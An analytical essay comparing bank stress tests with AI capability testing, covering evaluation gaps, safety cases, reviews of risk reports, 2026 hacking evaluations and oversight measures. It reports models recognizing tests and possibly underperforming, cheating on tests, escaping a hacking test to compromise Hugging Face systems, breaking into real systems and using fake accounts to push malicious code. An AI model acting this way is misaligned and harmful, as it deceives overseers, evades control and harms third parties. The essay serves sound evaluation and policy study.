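Suppose a bank would earn $2m on a sound loan, but failing the stress test because of it would cost the bank $10m. The bank believes there is a 20% chance that the secret model overstates the loan's risk enough to make the bank fail. Its expected gain is 0.8 × $2m − 0.2 × $10m = −$0.4m, so it doesn't make the loan. If the model were public, the bank could check whether the loan would make it fail, and would lend in the 80% of cases where it wouldn't. But the bank could also check a bad loan, and make it whenever the model understated its risk enough for the bank to pass.

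A regulator can reduce the harm from secrecy by making the test easier to pass, so that banks are less afraid of an unlucky result. But Leitner and Williams find that publishing the model is better when the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks it is testing. Roughly, a pass mark lenient enough to encourage a cautious bank may be too lenient for a reckless one, and the regulator can't tell the two apart.

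The theory implies that the case for publishing is strong if the main harm of the present system is that banks refuse good loans because they fear an unpredictable result. There is some evidence of this harm, since tested banks have lent less to riskier borrowers and charged small firms more. Secrecy is more valuable if the models have large blind spots that banks could exploit. The banks' complaint that the models are inaccurate therefore supports both sides, because publishing would let outsiders correct the errors but banks might exploit them first.

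The Fed could also have chosen something between full secrecy and full disclosure, such as publishing old models once it had replaced them or letting independent experts review the current ones in confidence. Either would let outsiders look for mistakes without telling banks exactly how next year's test will work. But neither would fully answer the banks' legal argument, because a bank would still face a requirement based on a model it had not seen.

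### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr's plan to set the buffers through ordinary regulation, instead of test results, would also leave the Fed with no legal duty, he argues, to publish its models and scenarios for comment. The Fed could keep them confidential and still publish each bank's results, while the rules on buffers would go through public comment like any others.

He would keep the buffer at 2.5% for most banks outside the group most important to the financial system. In that group, the tests have usually produced higher buffers for banks that trade heavily, so he would replace the difference with a requirement linked to their trading risks. If later tests repeatedly showed that the rules required too little capital, the Fed could propose changing them. In exceptional cases, it could order an individual bank to hold more capital.

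The plan has support from Daniel Tarullo, who led the Fed's work on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis and in 2016 first proposed the idea behind the stress capital buffer. In *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024), he argued that the test had since become less dynamic and that the Fed should consider separating it from capital requirements. A legal requirement should be stable and treat similar banks alike, but a test meant to find new dangers has to keep changing. Tarullo had hoped one exercise could do both, so his doubts carry more weight than those of someone who always opposed the link.

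The main difficulty is with banks that have unusual risks. Capital One and Citizens now have buffers of 4.5%, so a flat buffer of 2.5% would cut their total requirements from 9% to 7%. The requirement for Deutsche Bank's American arm would fall from 16% to 7%. Barr says he wants to prevent any fall in total capital across all banks, but an increase at the large trading banks would not protect depositors at a smaller bank whose requirement had fallen. The Fed would have to issue individual orders to many banks, or set the flat buffer higher and make some safe banks hold more capital than they need. Individual orders could bring back the original dispute, since a bank told to hold more capital because of a confidential test would again want to see the model.

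## What AI capability tests miss, and what a pass is worth

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that AI models have become harder to test reliably before release and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI developers concede much the same about their own tests. A pass is still some evidence that a model is safe, but how much depends on the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and nobody has a good estimate of that share.

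### Scores that depend on elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart give an example of better tools greatly raising a model's score. In a standard test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in every case after several attempts.

That example dates from 2024, but the problem remains. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which a single model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the software that supplied its tools and organized its work.

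A model's score on a safety test also depends on the test's format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that a score in one format did not predict the size of the difference. A developer who uses only multiple-choice questions, or tests a model without the tools it will later have, can therefore misjudge how safely it behaves.

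When testing for misuse by humans, evaluators only need to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and can train it further on the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if an attacker steals the model or the developer publishes it.

### Tests that fall behind the models

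A test is saturated when models complete nearly every task in it, so further gains in ability no longer raise the score. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were saturated by February 2026. According to Webull, the company said in August that its most concrete task-based tests of AI research ability were saturating, which made it less confident in its assessment.

Academic research also lags behind the best available models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using a general index of ability. The median gap was about 10 points, or 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by 4 points a year. However,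 many of the test dates are estimates, and the median gap was only 3.5 points among papers that gave a date. Few of these papers test for dangerous abilities, but a regulator who relies on published research will often read about models that developers have already surpassed.

Even a current test may miss a model that has only just become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place models on a single scale of danger. If *d* is a model's distance past the threshold and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests, assumed constant, then:

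chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − e^(−*r* × *d*)

With a sensitivity of 0.5, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing a model one unit past the threshold and a 70% chance at 2.4 units. If models advance by one unit a year, the chance reaches 50% about 1.4 years after they cross the threshold. Real dangers don't lie on a single scale, and Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity is hard to measure. But any imperfect test that is more likely to detect greater dangers would produce a delay.

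### Few tasks for many routes to harm

Evaluators can only write tasks for the dangers they think of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and notices biological threats that human experts have missed. No existing task would cover those threats, much as the Federal Reserve's severe recession scenario did not cover the rise in interest rates that ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

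Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current models as "jagged", meaning that a model may do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume that a model that fails the tasks they wrote would also fail the ones they left out, even if those are harder.

### Models that recognize tests

Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. A model that recognizes a test could also deliberately underperform on it.

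In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results, and found some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

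A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard it is to allow for this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they were aware of being tested, the improvement may not extend to real use.

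### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation.
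2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on tests of them.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call it unusually explicit and praise Google DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they found serious gaps in both steps.

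Google DeepMind based the need for stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no data or worked examples for this argument and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing over $460m in losses. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary checks into a powerful system without anyone needing to be stealthy.

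Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half the $1bn that the reviewers treat as severe. The CrowdStrike update cost an estimated $2bn or more in Britain alone. Both cases were accidents, but if an accidental flaw can get past the checks, a deliberate one probably can too.

For the second step, the reviewers asked whether the poor test results were more likely if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The tests of situational understanding were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped, so the stealth tests provided less evidence than the same number of separate tests would have. Google DeepMind also did not make clear whether the safety case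 covered the model alone or with the tools and memory it might have in use.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioral tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. They point out that companies in aviation and nuclear power must also show that their methods and organization are sound. They add that a pass may not stay valid for long, because developers are working to build many of the abilities in question into their products.

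The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They presented no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They were also unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, their standards would be too strict.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

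METR's reviewers have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

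METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey on several grounds:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%.
- The survey began by explaining that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a higher level of capability, which may have encouraged low answers.
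- Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, which could have put pressure on them, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.
- METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed it did. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

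METR also questioned what a reliable "no" would have proved. A model that can't entirely replace researchers might still run all their experiments while humans choose the direction of the research, and that alone could greatly speed up AI research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR had likewise said in its March review that it would be less confident if the model had not already been public. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

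The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model has goals or habits that its developer did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. It cited four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of them. Anthropic thought each kind alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger overall conclusion is reasonable if the four are independent. But if models' awareness of being tested affected the tests of both earlier and current models, the evidence from those tests shares a weakness.

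In METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt is especially damaging because a method that would give the same result whether the risk was high or low provides no evidence. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

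METR (2025) had accepted a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable. By November 2026, METR's reviewers still agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had said they had not crossed.

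### How much a pass lowers the risk

How much a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous and that every safe model passes. If the test catches 70 of the dangerous models, 930 models pass and 30 of those are dangerous, or 3.2%. If it catches only 30, 970 pass and 70 of those are dangerous, or 7.2%. Without any test, the figure is 10%.

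The result also depends on how common dangerous models are to begin with.

| Share of all models that are dangerous | Share of passing models that are dangerous, if the test catches 70% | The same, if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 23% | 41% |

METR's reasoning about Anthropic's models resembles the top row. The risk was low mainly because few models of that ability would be dangerous, and the tests added little. As models become more capable, passing an equally good test will provide less assurance.

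A second test reduces the risk only if it catches dangerous models that the first one missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, every safe model passes, and each test catches 70% of the dangerous ones. If the two tests are independent, 9 dangerous models get past both, and about 1% of passing models are dangerous. If both tests miss the same 30, the figure is 3.2%, the same as with one test. The overlap between Google DeepMind's stealth tests therefore affects how much using more than one of them reduces the risk.

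### When a test does more harm than good

Suppose each dangerous model does one unit of harm under a developer's normal safeguards, and the developer stops every model that the test catches. Without a test, the 100 dangerous models do 100 units of harm. The 70% test misses 30 of them, so the harm falls to 30 units.

Suppose that a pass leads developers to drop some safeguards, which doubles the harm from each dangerous model that gets through. Without a test, 100 dangerous models would do 100 units of harm. A test that catches 70% of them cuts this to 60 units, because 30 models get through, but a test that catches only 30% raises it to 140. In this example, the test reduces total harm only if it catches more than half of the dangerous models.

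More generally, if a pass multiplies the harm from a missed model by *m*, the test reduces harm only if its catch rate exceeds 1 − 1/*m*. If the harm triples, the test must catch more than two-thirds of dangerous models. If developers keep all their safeguards after a pass, *m* is 1 and any catch rate above zero helps. The required catch rate is higher if stopping a model prevents only part of its harm. For example, if a caught model still does a fifth of its harm and a pass doubles the harm from a missed one, the test must catch more than about 56%.

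The 2.5% floor on American banks' buffers limits this danger. For AI, there seems to be no good estimate of how much developers relax their safeguards after a pass, so both sides of the comparison are uncertain.

### Why nobody knows the catch rate

To measure a test's catch rate directly, evaluators would need a set of AI models they know to be dangerous and a count of how many the test flagged. Bank stress tests can be checked in a comparable way, against failures and loan losses. Mortgage defaults, for example, showed that the model used to test Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was wrong.

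AI has had few disasters against which to check a test's catch rate, and even ten would be too few to estimate it well. If a test had caught seven of ten dangerous models, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from 35% to 93%, which includes the 50% at which the test in the example begins to do net good.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a test works. Suppose 20 models pass and none causes a disaster. Even if every dangerous model eventually caused one, we would see this record 52% of the time with the test that catches 70% of dangerous models, and 22% of the time with the test that catches 30%. The evidence is weaker still in practice, because a dangerous model may do no harm for years if nobody happens to misuse it.

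Acting on a test result also removes the chance to check it. A developer who restricts a model after a bad result never learns whether the model would have caused harm. Similarly, the 2009 bank stress test may have helped prevent the recession in its scenario. A catch rate measured on last year's models may also not hold for this year's.

Even incidents that have already happened can be hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases of the company's models breaking into real systems. The search missed a group of records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. These incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests, where the company had full records. Harm done by a model's users would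 often be harder to trace.

Some ways of checking a test don't require waiting for a disaster. Evaluators can retest an old model with newer tools to learn how much the first test missed. Researchers who did this raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes another check, in which developers simulate real use, predict how often a model will misbehave, and compare the prediction with what users encounter after release.

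When OpenAI tried such forecasts, they were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 30 cases per million messages, the actual rate might be 20 or 45. That is accurate enough to be useful for common faults, but the method could not measure misbehavior rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages.

A single case of a dangerous behavior might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a developer examines a million conversations and finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 3,000 cases.

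### The reply that nothing better exists before release

Defenders of capability tests can accept these weaknesses and reply that no better evidence is available when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. Much of what reassured METR about Opus 4.6 came from public use, and a developer can't get that evidence before release. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

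The reply is convincing when uncertainty leads to more protection. In 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. An imperfect test used this way gives little false reassurance. Its main drawback is that some safe models have unnecessary safeguards.

The reply is much weaker as a reason to treat a pass as permission to drop safeguards. A test may be the best evidence available and still catch too few dangerous models to justify dropping them. A developer can also keep the safeguards whatever the result, or release the model to a small group first and gather some evidence from real use while fewer people are exposed.

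Evaluators can also get better evidence than scores alone before a model is released. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating on the tests. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR added that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

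## What follows a bad result: the 2026 tests of AI hacking ability

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on a bad result. The warning from Silicon Valley Bank's own liquidity test did little good because nobody acted on it firmly enough. In 2026 several AI models scored very highly on hacking tests, which is a bad result for safety. Their developers responded by limiting who could use the models, adding safeguards and pausing some training. But they mostly chose these measures themselves, and many dealt only with hacking.

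### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. Because the model's abilities had increased so much, Anthropic offered it only for defensive work, to a limited set of partners in a consortium called Project Glasswing. The consortium aimed to repair existing software before attackers had a similar model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model's system card, a long document on its abilities and risks, without also selling the model.

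The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network that was small and weakly defended. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would succeed 3 times or fewer in about 27% of sets of ten attempts, and 6 times or more in about 26%. But one success was enough to show that a model could carry out the whole attack.

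No rule obliged Anthropic to restrict the model. The system card, as quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for models with dangerous abilities. One way to read this is that the policy failed, since it would have allowed a general release. A commenter in the same discussion suggested a more charitable reading, that Anthropic limited the release because it had seen a specific threat. In either case, the restriction depended on the company's judgment at the time. The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its view of the risks, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline.

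On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic warned that its precautions were not perfect. The company limited the less guarded Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners.

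Defenders therefore had a nine-week head start over the public. It is hard to say whether that was long enough. Unlike a bank closing a capital shortfall, Anthropic had no measure of when the partners had done enough.

### What OpenAI's policy requires of a "Critical" model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release.

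A model reaches Critical in hacking if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

A halt is a severe remedy, but OpenAI writes the standard for ending it. A group of its leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and top management makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. A bank with the same power could fail a stress test and then decide how much capital it needed to pass.

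OpenAI had to apply the rule in the summer of 2026, to a model in development called Astra:

- On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
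- On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

Whether this followed the policy depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI stopped some development but continued smaller-scale training under the stricter controls. It could argue that it had specified those controls before it gave Astra the rating, so the condition for ending a halt was already met. The timing weakens that argument. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the policy in August 2026, after Astra had been built, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

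The capability tests were also not the only reason for the pause. Shortly before it, other OpenAI models had broken out of an internal hacking test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI cites both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and says the two-week pause followed the incident. A hacking test can lead to a real break-in, whereas running a bank stress test can't make a borrower default, though its results may mislead people.

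The safeguards for Astra's release mostly targeted hacking. In tests where users tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts worked. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts, so a request that the model accepts may still fail. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

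OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in which attacking the surrounding security systems was a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging unless Astra recognized that it was being tested.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

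| Model | Simulated network | Successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No success |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are at the Critical level.

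Luck is not a plausible explanation this time, because a model with a 78% success rate would win all 12 attempts only about 5% of the time. The test conditions are a stronger reason for doubt. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' safeguards against hacking were off, so the scores measure ability and not what a member of the public could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One standard security feature was off, and a setup error gave the models easier access than AISI intended.

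Some of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder, because real networks often contain old, neglected systems and staff an attacker can deceive. AISI also noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

Irregular, an outside tester, had reached a milder conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently, but a company that relied only on Irregular's test could have given the model a lower rating. OpenAI avoided this mistake in August by tightening its controls as soon as it could not rule out Critical ability.

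OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, so the December result did not lead the company to restrict it. The NCSC responded to the result by urging other organizations to reassess their defenses. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI had announced $1bn of help for defenders in September, mainly as subsidized access to its models, training and technical support. Helping defenders protects against more attacks than a filter on one company's model does, because once a water company repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it, whichever AI model the attacker has.

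### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability itself. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

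Moonshot's removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, which means that the model fails twice as often, in 19% of cases instead of 9.5%. The score still rose by 48 points from the previous model to the new one. It would have risen by 57.5 points without the removal, so Moonshot took away about a sixth of the gain. The new model's hacking ability is therefore still more worrying than the previous model's.

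The drop matters even less if attackers can retry. With two independent attempts at each task, the success rate would be 99.1% without the removal and 96.4% with it, a difference of less than 3 points. Retrying would help less if the model failed the same tasks every time. Those tasks might also be the most dangerous ones, in which case the average would understate the removal's benefit. A single score doesn't show which tasks the model fails or how dangerous they are.

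Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone can now run the model on their own computers, where Moonshot can't filter requests or withdraw access. They can also train it on the missing material. Removing material from training is one of the few safeguards that publication doesn't immediately undo, so it was probably worth doing. To learn how much the removal reduced the risk, evaluators could train the published model on cyberattack material and measure how quickly its score returned to 90.5%. If a few hours of cheap training were enough, the 81% score would be a poor guide to the danger from a determined attacker.

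### Reserves against a danger nobody tested

Capital covers losses from any cause, including a fraud that no scenario mentioned. It does so even if nobody notices the fraud quickly, because the bank already has the equity. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had far too little capital, and capital alone does not prevent bank runs.

Under OpenAI's policy, staff list the plausible ways each model could cause severe harm and match safeguards to each one. A danger gets its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. A danger that nobody can test yet therefore has no thresholds. The policy has a second list, with looser obligations, for dangers that need more study.

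If a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at running investment scams, a filter on hacking requests will stop almost none of them. Other safeguards, such as releasing a model in stages, limit harm of every kind. If 1% of the eventual users get the model first, and they are typical of the rest, a hidden danger has about 1% of the opportunities to do damage while the developer watches. But early users are often not typical. The Project Glasswing partners wanted to protect their software, so their experience would reveal little about what criminals might do with Mythos. Good security against theft also limits harm of every kind, because a stolen model loses its developer's filters and monitoring.

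The ability to stop a model is the closest equivalent to a general reserve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has used halts for more than one kind of problem. For example, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

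Thirty-five seconds is fast, but someone has to give the order first. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, its system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. An hour would be soon enough to interrupt even the fastest attack on AISI's network, but only if the monitors flagged it. They look for signs such as unauthorized access, stolen data, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. These signs cover many possible dangers, but not harm that looks like ordinary work.

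OpenAI also requires a model to pass behavioral tests before staff can use it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. This safeguard, too, depends on the tests detecting the problem. And no developer can halt a copy of a model that it has published or that someone has stolen.

General measures therefore reduce the contrast with capital, but they don't remove it. Staged release protects people only while it lasts, and a halt works only if someone notices the danger in time. Like capital, these protections cost money in advance. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. But a bank's losses are in money, so equity can make up for them exactly, while no reserve that an AI developer holds could make up for the deaths of thousands of people.

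### Who can make a developer act

Large American banks have to meet capital requirements set by law and regulation, but AI developers mostly apply rules that they wrote and can change.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The usual argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports on critics who faulted the company for the decision. OpenAI's policy addresses the same problem by allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase can't cite a rival bank's lower capital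 as a reason to reduce its own.

METR's reviewers had suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing this before observing the full effect in current models, because waiting for proof may delay the warning until it is too late. But after the February change, meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to pause unilaterally.

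Governments have so far relied heavily on advice and disclosure. In October, American agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency urged developers to contain models better during tests and to use independent testers. The guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Developers also have some legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

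In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. In October, the company called on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to help set the pace of development. A binding rule would reduce the fear of losing ground to rivals, since rivals, at least those in the same country, would have to follow it too.

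Members of Congress have made three major proposals, but none had become law by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them would go further, in different ways.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A bad test result could then stop a release even if the developer objected. That would be closer to the Federal Reserve's old power to reject a bank's payouts than anything in the companies' policies is. But approval at release comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by models that were still in internal testing.

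The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would intervene earlier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability is the nearest thing in either bill to bank capital, because a developer would have to pay for such harm whether or not anyone had tested for it. It would also give developers a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. But a company could not pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage if that exceeded its assets, and liability for unintended actions may not cover crimes in which the model does what the criminal intends.

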